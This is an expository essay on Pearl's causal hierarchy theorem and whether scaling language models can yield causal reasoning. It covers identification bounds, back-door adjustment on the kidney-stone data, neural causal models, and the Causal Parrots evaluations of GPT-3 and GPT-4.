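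Exceptions with zero volume can still be common in the world, because volume describes the space of possible models, not how often nature or industry produces each kind. For example, a digital circuit that works as designed is deterministic, and engineers make a great many of them. Ibeling and Icard remark that a researcher who sets aside a "negligible" set of cases should say why that set deserves it. Researchers who infer causal graphs from observations use the same kind of argument for the opposite purpose. They commonly assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only where the graph makes them so, never because two influences happen to cancel exactly. A standard defence of this assumption is that, for any given graph, the exceptions have measure zero.

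### How the proof works

The proof treats the two gaps separately. For each, it takes an arbitrary model and constructs a rival model that fits the same data.

To separate association from intervention, the rival model replaces all the original mechanisms with a single hidden factor. The factor's value is a complete row of data, drawn with the same probability as in the original model, and each variable takes its value from that row. In the barometer example, the hidden factor would determine a whole day's pressure, barometer reading and weather. The log would look the same, but no variable would affect any other. Forcing the pressure down would therefore leave the probability of a storm at 0.24, whereas in the original model it rises to 0.8. This construction doesn't work if the variables in the original model are unrelated. For such models, the rival instead adds a dependence that never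 shows up in the records, like the idle clause in the two-coin example.

The step from interventions to counterfactuals takes more care, because most changes to the equations alter the result of some experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues shift a small probability ε between background settings so that the changes cancel. In terms of the four responses, this means moving a share ε of all patients from the *always* group to the *helped* group, and another share ε from the *never* group to the *harmed* group. Among treated patients, the recovery rate loses ε from the *always* group and gains ε from the *helped* group. Among untreated patients, it loses the same ε and gains ε from the *harmed* group. Every trial gives the same result as before, but the share of patients whom the treatment helps has grown by ε. The method requires some patients of the right kinds to move, and almost every model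 has them. With more variables, the shift must leave the result of every possible experiment unchanged, and most of the technical work goes into ensuring this.

The two models may disagree only slightly, because ε can be small. Bareinboim and colleagues apply the method to their model of the drug and high blood pressure with ε = 0.005. The altered model matches the original in every observation and experiment, but the share of patients who would survive both with high blood pressure induced and with it prevented differs by half a percentage point. Few physicians would change a prescription over a difference that small. The theorem guarantees that observations and experiments leave some counterfactual question unsettled, but it sets no minimum on how much the possible answers differ.

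### What no experiment can confirm

A measure-zero result depends on a choice of measure. Ibeling and Icard prove a version of the theorem that does not, and it supports a different conclusion about which assumptions a researcher could check in principle.

A hypothesis is statistically verifiable if there is a series of tests, on more and more data, that accept it with a probability approaching 1 when it is true and with no more than a fixed probability when it is false. A researcher can verify that two variables are dependent, but not that they are independent, because there might always be a dependence too weak for the data so far to reveal. Verifiable hypotheses correspond exactly to what topologists call open sets, meaning that if a hypothesis holds for one probability distribution, it also holds for all sufficiently similar ones. The hypothesis must hold for these similar distributions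 too because finite data can only locate a probability to within a margin.

The models whose experimental results determine the answer to every counterfactual question form a meager set, meaning roughly that the set is full of holes. In this setting, a meager set contains no nonempty open set. Nobody could therefore verify that they were dealing with one of these models, even with a fresh sample from every conceivable experiment at every step. The result still holds when the time order of the variables is known, and it extends to systems with infinitely many variables, which the original theorem does not cover.

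Experiments therefore cannot verify any assumption strong enough to yield all counterfactuals from experimental data. One such assumption is "This treatment never harms anyone." It sets the *harmed* shares to zero, which is enough to fix all eight shares when there are two binary variables. A trial could refute the assumption if treated patients did worse than untreated ones. But if treated patients do better, the treatment may still have harmed a few patients while helping a larger number, and a larger trial would not reveal whether it had.

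### How far data narrow the answer

Unsettled answers can still have limits. The share of people in the *helped* group has a formal name, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, because for them X = 1 is both necessary and sufficient for Y = 1. Write p₁ for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) and p₀ for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). Then p₁ is the *helped* share plus the *always* share, and p₀ is the *harmed* share plus the *always* share. The *helped* share must be at least p₁ − p₀. It cannot exceed p₁, nor can it exceed 1 − p₀, since these people all have Y = 0 when X = 0. Hence

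max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

When p₁ = p₀ = 1/2, the share of patients the treatment helps can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The model Y = U gives 0, Y = X xor U gives 1/2, and a construction by Ibeling and Icard reaches every value in between. A more decisive treatment narrows the range. If 90% of patients recover with the treatment and 10% without it, it helps between 80% and 90% of them. If nobody recovers without it, the range shrinks to a single number, p₁.

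Observations bound the effects of interventions in a similar way. The data record the outcome under X = 1 for people who had X = 1 without intervention, but for everyone else, Y under X = 1 could be 0 or 1. So P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is at least P(X = 1, Y = 1) and at most P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0). In the supplement example, these bounds are 1/2 and 1, and each of the two models gives one of them.

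For a binary treatment and outcome, these limits give the difference p₁ − p₀ a range that is always exactly 1 wide and always includes zero, no matter how much data there is. Zero is always possible because the rival model from the proof, in which one hidden factor determines the whole row and the treatment has no effect, fits any observations. Without assumptions, a learner with only observations can therefore rule out some effect sizes but cannot establish that the treatment has any average effect.

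### Kidney stones and the back door

Causal inference consists largely of finding assumptions that close this gap. In a 1986 paper whose data have become a textbook case, Charig and colleagues compared the success rates of open surgery for kidney stones and a newer operation that removes the stone through a small puncture.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
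| Puncture | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery succeeded more often than puncture on both small and large stones, but less often overall. The figures are correct, and the reversal arises because large stones are harder to treat and made up 263 of the 350 open operations but only 80 of the 350 punctures. Stone size is a confounder because it affected both the choice of operation and its success.

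Pearl's back-door criterion gives the conditions under which a researcher can correct for this. A set of variables Z is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on Y if

1. no variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of X, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

Such a path is a "back door" through which X and Y can be associated without X doing anything. If Z meets both conditions, then

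P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The ordinary success rate P(y | x) is also an average over the values of Z, but its weights are P(z | x), the mix of stones that one operation happened to receive. The formula substitutes the mix among all patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%). The adjusted rates are

- open surgery: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833;
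- puncture: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779.

The ranking reverses. If size is the only thing that affects both the choice of operation and the outcome, open surgery raises the success rate by about five percentage points.

The drug model of Bareinboim and colleagues provides a check because its true effects are known. Natural resistance influenced treatment only through blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure blocks the back-door path even if nobody can measure resistance. This adjustment changes the recorded survival rates of 74% and 32% to 25% and 40%, which exactly match the model's true survival rates when everyone is treated and when nobody is.

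All of this depends on the graph, which the table does not contain. The same counts for the same 700 patients could appear in a table whose columns recorded whether a patient developed a fever after the operation, with "no fever" in place of "small stones" and "fever" in place of "large stones". Fever would then be a result of the operation, open surgery would cause far more of it, and it would be associated with failure. Condition 1 forbids adjusting for such a variable, because that would hide one of the ways open surgery does harm. If nothing else affected both the operation and the outcome, the totals on the right would be the correct comparison, and the puncture would be better by about five percentage points. The difference between the two cases is that stone size can be measured before the operation and the fever only after it, which the counts do not show.

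Under another graph, neither answer follows from the table. If surgeons also considered a patient's general health when choosing a treatment, and nobody recorded their judgement, there is a back-door path that adjusting for the table's columns can't block. The table then gives only bounds on the success rates across all patients, which are 39% to 89% for open surgery and 41% to 91% for the puncture.

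The effect of X on Y can sometimes be computed even when a hidden factor confounds them. Suppose X affects Y only through a measured variable Z, and the hidden factor has no influence on Z except through X. Then the data give the effect of X on Z directly, adjusting for X gives the effect of Z on Y, and combining the two gives the effect of X on Y. Bareinboim and colleagues derive this "front-door" formula, like the back-door one, from the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The rules are complete, meaning that, given a graph, an effect is computable from the available data if and only if some sequence of them removes every unwanted do(x). Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, treat all three rungs this way, with each rung requiring more detailed information than the one below.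 Bareinboim (2025) describes the process as an engine that takes a question, some data and a model that encodes assumptions, and determines whether the question has a computable answer.

### A network that could represent the truth

Neural networks can approximate any function to any precision, given enough units. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that this does not guarantee that a large enough network, trained on data from a causal system, will come to represent that system. The network can fit observational data perfectly and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly.

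"The Causal-Neural Connection" defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose background factors are random numbers between 0 and 1. Its first theorem shows that for any structural causal model with finitely many possible values and no circular equations, some neural causal model gives the same answers on all three rungs.

However, training on observations does not find that model, because for almost every true system, other neural causal models match the observations perfectly but predict different causal effects. With the supplement data, one network might learn to compute Y by copying U and another by copying X. Both reach the lowest possible prediction error, so that error cannot be used to choose between them. Which one training produces depends on incidental features of the architecture, the starting point and the training procedure.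 Making the networks larger does not solve this problem, because it only expands what they can represent, and they could already represent the true system.

Xia and colleagues then add a causal graph by restricting each network's inputs to those the graph allows. To test whether the graph and data together determine an effect, they train two copies of the model. Both must fit the observations, but a second term in the objective pushes the estimated effect up in one copy and down in the other. If the effect is identifiable, meaning that only one value is compatible with the graph and the data, the two estimates match. Otherwise they differ. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, this procedure identifies the same effects as the do-calculus.

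They tried it on eight small graphs with binary outcomes, four with an identifiable effect and four without. The gap between the copies slowly closed in the identifiable cases and quickly opened in the others. In one of the unidentifiable graphs, the "bow", X affects Y and a hidden factor affects both, as in the supplement example. The procedure classified this graph correctly throughout.

Xia and colleagues also trained an ordinary generative network without a graph and used its P(y | x) as an estimate of P(y | do(x)). With more samples, this network matched the distribution of the data more closely, but its estimate of the effect stayed wrong in three of the four graphs where the effect is identifiable. In the fourth, the two probabilities happen to be equal. The networks with a graph improved both estimates, but the researchers had supplied the graph, and the experiments do not show how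 a network might acquire one.

### What the theorem leaves open

Collapse requires the lower rung to determine the answer to every question on the higher one. Without collapse, at least one of those questions can't be answered from the lower rung alone, but others, including counterfactual ones, may still have exact answers.

In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients choose between treatment by an AI system and treatment by a human doctor. In the records, 90% of those who choose the AI system survive the year, against 80% of those who choose the doctor. A randomised trial gives the opposite ranking, with 89% surviving under the AI system and 94% under the doctor. On the counterfactual rung, the best policy is to give all patients the treatment they would not have chosen. This would raise survival from 80% to 85% among patients inclined towards the doctor, and from 90% to 98%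 among those inclined towards the AI system.

Bareinboim and colleagues use the case to show how conclusions can change from rung to rung. But records and trial together are enough to compute these particular counterfactuals. Three quarters of the patients choose the AI system. The trial's 89%, or 88.75% before rounding, must be an average of the 90% among those patients and an unknown rate q among the rest:

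0.8875 = 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × q,

so q = 0.85. No such calculation reveals what share of patients the AI system would save and the doctor would not. For that share there are only bounds.

The theorem also does not apply to a learner that starts with fewer candidate models. It compares M* with every structural causal model on the same variables, and assumptions rule out most of these models. If the graph is known, no background factor affects more than one observed variable, and every combination of values occurs, then observations determine the effect of every intervention. If the form of the equations is also restricted, observations can even determine the entire model. Ibeling and Icard note that this happens when the equations are linear and the background factors are independent of one another and have non-Gaussian distributions.

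The mathematics doesn't depend on where a learner gets its assumptions. They might come from a textbook, from experiments on a related system, or from the way someone designed the learner, and defenders of scaling rely on this point. The assumptions might also be correct by luck. A person who always takes correlation for causation would be exactly right about the supplement if Y = X, but couldn't tell from the records that the assumption was correct in this case.

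## Does the theorem refute the scaling hypothesis?

In 2018, five years before GPT-4, Pearl argued that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. He thought no amount of passive observation could remove this limit, even in principle. In one of his examples, a shop wants to know how sales would change if it doubled a price. Its records may include earlier price rises, but the market may have been different then. Unless the shop can reproduce those conditions exactly, its customers' past reactions are a poor guide.

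He also anticipated the reply that deep learning is more than curve fitting because its designers work hard to avoid overfitting, or learning the accidents of a sample instead of the pattern behind it. In his view this made no difference, because the system still referred to nothing outside its data. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he described deep-learning systems as "all stuck there on the level of associations".

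In *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) turned this into an argument about scale. They wrote that the causal hierarchy theorem "seems to disprove the scaling hypothesis", because it appears to imply that foundation models will never perform causal inference, however much data and however many parameters they have. But they suspected that models might still manage it, because under the theorem causal inference requires causal assumptions, and the text that models train on might contain some.

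### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The training data are observational.
2. Scale adds samples and parameters but no causal assumptions.
3. Observational data alone do not determine the answers to questions on the higher rungs.
4. Therefore no amount of scale yields causal inference.

Only the third line is a theorem. The first two describe how developers train models, so whether they are true depends on training practice. The conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow.

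### What training text records

Training text is observational data about writing, because nobody intervened on the people who wrote it. But the theorem compares rungs for a single system, and the writing of text is a different system from the ones the text describes, such as the weather.

If the training text often contains the question "If I push the mercury down, will there be a storm?" and the answer is usually "no", a model that predicts text well will give "no" a high probability after that question. This probability is on the association rung because it concerns which words follow which. But "no" is also the correct answer to a question about intervening on a barometer. The people who wrote the text worked that out, by experiment or from physics, before the model was trained.

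The theorem still applies to the writing itself. Articles that mention a randomised trial may also tend to use cautious language. An editor who made every author mention a trial would be intervening on the writing, and without further assumptions, a collection of finished articles can't settle whether that would make the articles more cautious.

Reading about an experiment can provide strong evidence for one causal model over another, even when observational records can't distinguish them. The two supplement models produce identical records, but the supplement either does nothing (Y = U) or determines who is healthy (Y = X). A reader who considers the models equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1, and more records of who took the supplement and who was healthy leave those odds unchanged. The reader then finds a report of an experiment in which a researcher picked ten people at random and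 had them all take the supplement. All ten were healthy a year later. This result was certain if the supplement determines health, but had a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, if it does nothing. Reading this report therefore moves the odds to 1,024 to 1 in favour of an effect.

But reports can be wrong. If one researcher in ten would report ten healthy people regardless of the outcome, the probability of such a report when the supplement does nothing is 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101. The odds then rise only to about 10 to 1. A thousand web pages copying the report would not change those odds, but matching reports from three independent, equally unreliable teams would raise them to about 970 to 1. More text therefore helps with causal questions only if it adds independent evidence, which a count of training tokens does not measure.

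The calculation also assumes that authors are more likely to report an effect when there is one. If that assumption is false, a model can still reproduce what authors would write, but its answers won't be true.

Text can also state a causal graph explicitly, which a table of data cannot do, however many rows it has. Willig and colleagues use the well-known correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates as an example. We can't tell from the figures alone whether chocolate makes people cleverer. But a sentence explaining that national wealth pays for both research facilities and chocolate identifies wealth as the confounder and tells the reader that it affects both variables. Willig and colleagues call such patterns in text "correlations on top of causation" and describe them with a meta-model, a causal model whose variables represent causal facts about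 another system.

So the premise that the training data are observational holds for the writing itself, but not for many of the systems people write about.

### Pearl's revision

Pearl accepted this reply in an interview with Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023). He said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made him reconsider his proof, because he had not taken into account that the training text might itself contain causal information, which a program could cite without any experience of the underlying data. Mackenzie asked whether AI programs were still on the lowest rung of the ladder, where the two had placed them in their 2018 book. Pearl replied that this had changed. The ladder's restrictions no longer held, he said, because the data were now text, which may contain information from the higher levels.

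Pearl had tried ChatGPT on an example from the book, in which a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. ChatGPT first raised side issues, such as the danger of shooting people. With more prompting, it answered that the second rifleman could still have killed the prisoner. Its final answer, which Pearl graded A+, was that he would still be dead. It correctly called this a case of overdetermination, where an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

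That answer started from two additional facts: each rifleman always fires on the signal, and one shot is enough to kill. These facts are the equations of a structural causal model. Let C = 1 if the captain signals, R₁ = 1 if the first rifleman fires, R₂ = 1 if the second fires, and D = 1 if the prisoner dies. Then R₁ = C, R₂ = C, and D = 1 if either rifleman fires. To answer the question, we set R₁ to 0 and recompute. The signal came, so R₂ = 1 and D = 1. The theorem does not rule this out, because the answer follows from the equations and requires no inference from data. The exchange is weak evidence about ChatGPT's reasoning, though, since the story had been in print for five years and may have been in its training data.

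However, Pearl said that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own to fit new knowledge into. He predicted that a user who moved on to a problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations, would have to start prompting from scratch. Experiments can test this prediction. He compared the models to a student whose teachers had learned everything from books and never experimented. One can learn a lot about causes that way, he said, but people also have an innate causal template that they keep updating.

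In a later, undated interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he said more precisely that language models take in "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me", rather than samples of patients who smoke or do not smoke. These include papers by doctors who have already interpreted such samples. He said language models therefore have information from a higher level of the ladder, though biased by the writers' opinions, and do not violate the ladder's restrictions.

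This account is better than the one Pearl gave Mackenzie. If the restrictions had stopped holding, the theorem would have to contain an error, and nobody has found one. Pearl instead gave up the assumption that a learning machine's data come from the bottom rung.

### What scale adds besides samples

The premise that scale adds no causal assumptions holds for a table with fixed columns, but developers of language models do more than add rows to such a table. Adding rows makes estimates of the same probabilities more precise, and Xia and colleagues showed that a larger network can fit those probabilities perfectly and still predict the wrong causal effects.

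Every architecture and training method favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This preference, called inductive bias, can act as an assumption. A network that favours the simplest formula would learn Y = X from the supplement records, which is correct only if the supplement works.

On his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, Pearl objects to attempts to dismiss causal inference as a kind of inductive bias. He also denies that deep learning's data-fitting methods could ever acquire it. The supplement example supports him in part, because the network's inductive bias selects an answer without giving any reason to believe it.

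However, the assumptions that human analysts write down can also be impossible to check against the data. Pearl illustrated causal inference in 2018 with a graph in which Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. He pointed out that its assumptions have no testable consequences, so the result "must lean entirely on the assumptions encoded in the graph". Still, a colleague can dispute the analyst's assumptions because they are stated, whereas a network's biases are hard to read from its parameters.

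Broad training text is probably a more important source of assumptions. The kidney-stone counts alone do not show whether to adjust for the variable that divides the patients. A model trained on enough medical text could infer this from the variable's name. It would adjust for stone size, which was fixed before the surgeon chose an operation, but not for a fever that came afterwards.

Larger and more varied text contains more background knowledge of this kind, so in this respect scaling up the data does add causal assumptions. The scaling hypothesis predicts what a model will be able to do after training on more data, and doesn't require the model to invent its knowledge. A sceptic could therefore fairly credit the people who wrote the text rather than scale, without contradicting the hypothesis.

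Reinforcement learning weakens the premise further, since the learner's own actions produce new data. When Mackenzie asked whether this lets machines reach the second level, Pearl placed them at "level one and three-fourths". He said that after many games, a chess program can decide that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But he said it can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, or combine what it has learned about A and B separately to predict the result of doing both.

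To illustrate his point about combinations, suppose two drugs are each harmless when taken alone. Together they might be harmless or poisonous, and trials that give each patient only one drug would have the same results in either case. But he goes too far about untried moves, because chess programs routinely evaluate positions well that they have never encountered. They rely on another assumption, that similar positions tend to have similar values, which is a good assumption in chess. How much a language model learns about causes in this way depends on what it acts on.

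### From some questions to all of them

Even if a model trained only on observational records and brought no assumptions to them, the theorem would not show that no amount of scale yields causal inference. That conclusion requires the data to leave every higher-rung question open, and the theorem states only that they leave some open.

The sceptic is nearly right about a learner with no assumptions, because observations alone never establish that a treatment has any average effect. But a range is sometimes enough for a decision. Every model that fits the supplement records implies that at least half the population would be healthy if everyone took the supplement. An official who would approve it as long as at least 40% ended up healthy needs no further information.

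With a few assumptions, the difference becomes large. If stone size is the only confounder, we can calculate both treatments' success rates exactly from the kidney-stone data. But with the same data and graph, we can only say that between about 5% and 22% of patients would have recovered after open surgery but not after the puncture.

The theorem also applies to people, including epidemiologists, so it doesn't show that causal reasoning is impossible. People reach causal conclusions by experimenting, reading about other people's experiments, or making assumptions. To argue from the theorem that language models are limited, a sceptic has to name something that people have and the models lack.

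Pearl's candidates include the innate template and curiosity. He illustrated curiosity to The Peterman Post with a baby who plays with toys in a crib until it understands that the green ones make a noise and the yellow ones do not. Both proposals may be correct, but they are hypotheses about minds and machines, and neither follows from the theorem. It also matters how much of an adult's causal knowledge comes from other people; most people who believe that smoking causes cancer, for example, have never examined the data.

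The theorem shows that training on observational records of a system, at any scale, does not by itself guarantee correct answers about interventions on that system. But the scaling hypothesis is a claim about ability, and a model can answer correctly even when its data don't determine the answer, because its assumptions may happen to be true.

### Systems that no text describes

The sceptical argument is strongest when the system is new. A foundation model might be given a table of measurements from a process that nobody has written about or intervened on, with no meaningful column names and no description from the user. Nothing the model has read is then relevant, the data are purely observational, and the theorem applies in full. Doubling the parameters, the training text or the time spent on an answer would not rule out any of the causal models that fit the table.

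The kidney-stone counts would fit this description if someone relabelled the columns P, Q and R. One operation looks better after adjusting for one of the columns, and the other looks better without the adjustment. From the relabelled table alone, a surgeon or a model of any size would have to guess which operation is better.

Pearl takes the same view. He told The Peterman Post that language models faced with raw data will be "in the same difficulty as you are". He proposed a test in which the system receives raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, along with some experiments to run, and has to work as an automated scientist. He thinks today's language models could not do this without access to articles from the internet.

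Smoking is a poor subject for the test because so much has been written about it. A more serious problem is that experiments supply data from the intervention rung, so the theorem no longer implies that the system cannot answer questions about those interventions. Pearl's expectation that the system would fail is therefore a conjecture about the abilities of language models, and it could be false without affecting the theorem. However, even unlimited experiments would leave some counterfactual questions open.

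Willig and colleagues also cautioned against relying on language models alone, because there was no reason to expect them to generalise causally and because they could not process observations as methods for discovering causal structure do. They did think language models could give such methods a head start. The second reason is weaker now that language models can write and run statistical programs, but adjusting for confounders still requires knowing which variables they are.

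Most real systems are at least partly described already. A new drug usually belongs to a known chemical family, a new factory obeys familiar physics, and measurements often come with dates that show which event happened first. Text about similar systems supplies some of the missing assumptions, but the answer depends on how similar those systems are in the ways that matter. A drug that resembles an older one but works differently could mislead a language model or a pharmacologist. The limit therefore matters most in scientific discovery, where there is the least relevant text.

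### Who still asserts a ceiling

*Causality in the Age of AI Scaling*, the abstract for a 2026 workshop at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, treats whether causal abilities can emerge from scale alone as an open question. Some recent papers argue with more certainty that they can or that they cannot.

In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai (2025) argues that language models have a "causal ceiling". He identifies next-token prediction with Granger causality, a statistical notion from economics. One series of measurements Granger-causes a second if its past values improve forecasts of the second beyond what the second's own past provides. By this standard a falling barometer can Granger-cause a storm, so Bai rightly places the notion on the first rung, association. He concludes that a model trained only on passive first-rung text cannot truly carry out interventions or reason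 counterfactually, and that reinforcement learning combined with search can at most imitate how people write about them.

This argument assumes that the training data are observational, and Bai does not separate the text from the systems it describes. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his own proof that, under ideal pretraining, a model's next-token probabilities match those of the people who wrote the text. If people usually answer a causal question correctly, such a model would usually answer it correctly too. Bai could still call the answers "predictive mimicry", but the causal hierarchy theorem does not support that label, because it concerns which answers the data determine, not how a system arrives at them.

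Wu and Yu (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, published in a Chinese philosophy of science journal, conclude the opposite, that GPT-4 has "thoroughly disproved" Pearl's critique of AI. They reject the premise that Bai accepts, arguing that Pearl considered only causal reasoning from data and overlooked causal reasoning from knowledge, which text contains. But they also write that ChatGPT answered questions on the upper rungs using only first-rung knowledge. These two claims are compatible only if the first rung refers to associations between words and the knowledge is about the world those words describe.

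GPT-4 was evidence against Pearl's 2018 description of what learning machines could do, but it did not refute his ladder of causation. Wu and Yu overstate his 2023 interview when they say he conceded that his idea of the ladder was wrong. Even so, they do not think structural causal models are obsolete. They think language models display causal ability by recognising patterns in language, which is different from possessing it, and that difficult cases still require an explicit model and data. They also leave open the more radical possibility that causal inference is itself a very abstract form of pattern recognition.

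Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defends a ceiling on other grounds. His argument depends mainly on the premise that scale adds no causal assumptions. He holds that deep-learning systems remain on the lowest rung unless someone gives them additional structure. He accepts that reasoning models have narrowed the gap on familiar kinds of intervention questions, but attributes this to better completion of causal-sounding text. As evidence, he writes that their performance falls sharply on unfamiliar causal graphs and on renamed variables. He cites a 2023 benchmark but no study for the results he reports from 2024 to 2026.

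Even if those results are accurate, they measure particular models and do not follow from the theorem. Extra time to think cannot answer a question that the data leave open, so the improvement Bakshi describes suggests that the earlier models were failing on questions that could be answered. He accepts that neural networks may eventually overcome the limitation. A sharp fall in performance after renaming the variables would still be informative, because renaming leaves the causal structure intact and only stops the model from drawing on what it has read about the familiar variables.

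## Do language models reason about causes or repeat what they have read?

A language model may answer a question about an intervention correctly because someone already worked out the answer and wrote it down. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that this is the only way language models get such questions right. The paper grew out of the earlier one by Willig and colleagues, and its title adapts "stochastic parrots", Bender and colleagues' 2021 label for language models.

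### A causal graph as data

The conjecture depends on the idea of a meta-model. *Causal Parrots* calls one structural causal model "meta" to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions on the second. A variable in a meta-model can have a whole causal graph as its value.

The example is again the correlation between chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates, which Messerli put at 0.79 in a 2012 article. Zečević and colleagues model it with three yes-or-no variables and three fair coins. Z = 1 (the country is rich) if the first coin lands heads. X = 1 (high chocolate consumption) if the country is rich and the second coin lands heads. Y = 1 (many laureates) if the country is rich and the third coin lands heads.

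A quarter of countries then have many laureates. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half do, because all of them are rich and only the third coin determines whether they have many laureates. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would not change wealth or the third coin, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/4. A rival model in which chocolate itself produces laureates fits the same counts of chocolate and laureates but gives 1/2 for this probability.

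The meta-model has a single variable, W, whose value is the graph X ← Z → Y. Zečević and colleagues write it as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each possible cause and a column for each possible effect. Row Z has a 1 under X and Y, and every other entry is 0. Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate (X) to laureates (Y). Forcing X therefore doesn't change the distribution of Y, and the answer is P(Y = 1), or 1/4. A sentence in a language model's training data that explains the correlation by national wealth gives the model the same causal information as W.

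W does not contain the number 1/4, though. To get it, a reader has to take the graph from W and the rate P(Y = 1) from ordinary records, then apply the rule that forcing a variable changes only what lies downstream of it. This requires a small amount of causal reasoning after reciting W. Other sentences state the effect of an intervention directly, such as "making people eat more chocolate would not win a country more prizes". Training text contains both kinds of sentence, and a model that can use only the second kind reasons much less well than one that can use the first.

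### The conjecture and its proof

Zečević and colleagues state their conjecture in symbols and in words, and the two versions differ. In symbols, a language model's answer to a causal question is correct exactly when it minimises the training error. In words, the model is right only because the fact was in its training data and stating it was the best response under the training objective. The version in words is stronger because it rules out correct answers that the training text never stated. A general procedure for working out answers would give such answers, and it might also minimise the training error.

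To prove that language models repeat causal facts they have read, someone would have to identify the meta-model that generated those facts in the training text, show that the facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and show that language models give them. Zečević and colleagues considered the first two steps infeasible, or at least "fiendishly difficult", and tested only the third. This limits what their experiments can establish, because a model that reasons well would also give the correct facts.

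### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, and later added GPT-4. All four are now several generations old, so the scores are no guide to what current models can do.

The physics test had 36 questions about everyday scenes, such as where a ball ends up if someone puts it on a tilted board above a bucket. The researchers marked the answers by hand and accepted any plausible outcome. A second test had 20 questions about causal chains, starting with "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" and extending to ten variables. Some questions were about only part of a chain, and others shuffled the statements or the letters. The researchers then repeated this test with up to eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out. A third test used short chains of words, some real and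 some invented.

| Test | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics, 36 questions | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |
| Causal chains, 20 questions | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Causal chains, best result with worked examples | 100% | 75% | 80% | not run |
| Chains of words, 15 questions | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |

Some of the physics answers do look like recitation. When asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, every model except GPT-4 chose the metal. When the prompt instead said that most people choose the metal and broke off at "but in reality", GPT-3 continued correctly that they weigh the same. The extra words, which contain no physics, resemble the way people introduce a trick question, and text that begins like that usually ends with the right answer.

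GPT-3's results on the chain questions are harder to explain as recitation. Saying "yes" to everything would have scored 75%, and with worked examples Luminous and OPT drifted towards giving one answer throughout, so their gains mean little. GPT-3 also got the "no" questions right, answering all 20 correctly after four worked examples, none of which had more than three variables. Zečević and colleagues object that a model given a worked example may be mirroring somebody else's thought process, but extending a pattern from three variables to ten, with new letters, would normally count as applying a rule.

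GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains of the invented words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg" without any worked examples, while GPT-3 answered none correctly. Six yes-or-no questions make a short test, and random guessing would get them all right once in 64 attempts. If the result is sound, GPT-4 inferred the answers from causal facts in the prompt, since it could not have memorized facts about invented words.

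Zečević and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have been trained on the physics and chain questions, though they say they cannot prove it. A workshop version of their paper was already public while OpenAI was training GPT-4, and they had sent the questions to OpenAI's servers under terms that let the company use them.

In the last group of experiments, the models only had to recall facts. The researchers took six small systems with accepted causal graphs, including the kidney-stone study, and asked the models about every ordered pair of variables in five wordings. They scored the resulting graphs by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. GPT-3 averaged between 0.11 and 0.47 on the six graphs, and GPT-4 between 0.51 and 0.64 on five of them. Small changes in wording affected the results. For example,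 GPT-3 produced a noticeably different graph when the question used "causality" instead of "cause".

They also built a program that could only look up stored sentences. From ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, they took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs, wrote each in five wordings, and added the same sentences with cause and effect swapped. To answer a question, the program found the most similar sentence and gave "yes" if it came from the true set and "no" if it came from the swapped one. This lookup did about as well as asking GPT-3 directly, and better on the driving and cancer graphs, for which the researchers had found matching facts in ConceptNet. So on these questions, GPT-3 showed no ability beyond looking things up. However, GPT-3's answers depended on whether a question asked about a direction or only about a connection, while the lookup's did not.

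### Cause-effect pairs and memorised benchmarks

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported much more favourable results in the same year. They gave language models only the names of variables and asked which was the cause. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods in these tests on several public datasets, even though the statistical methods had the measurements.

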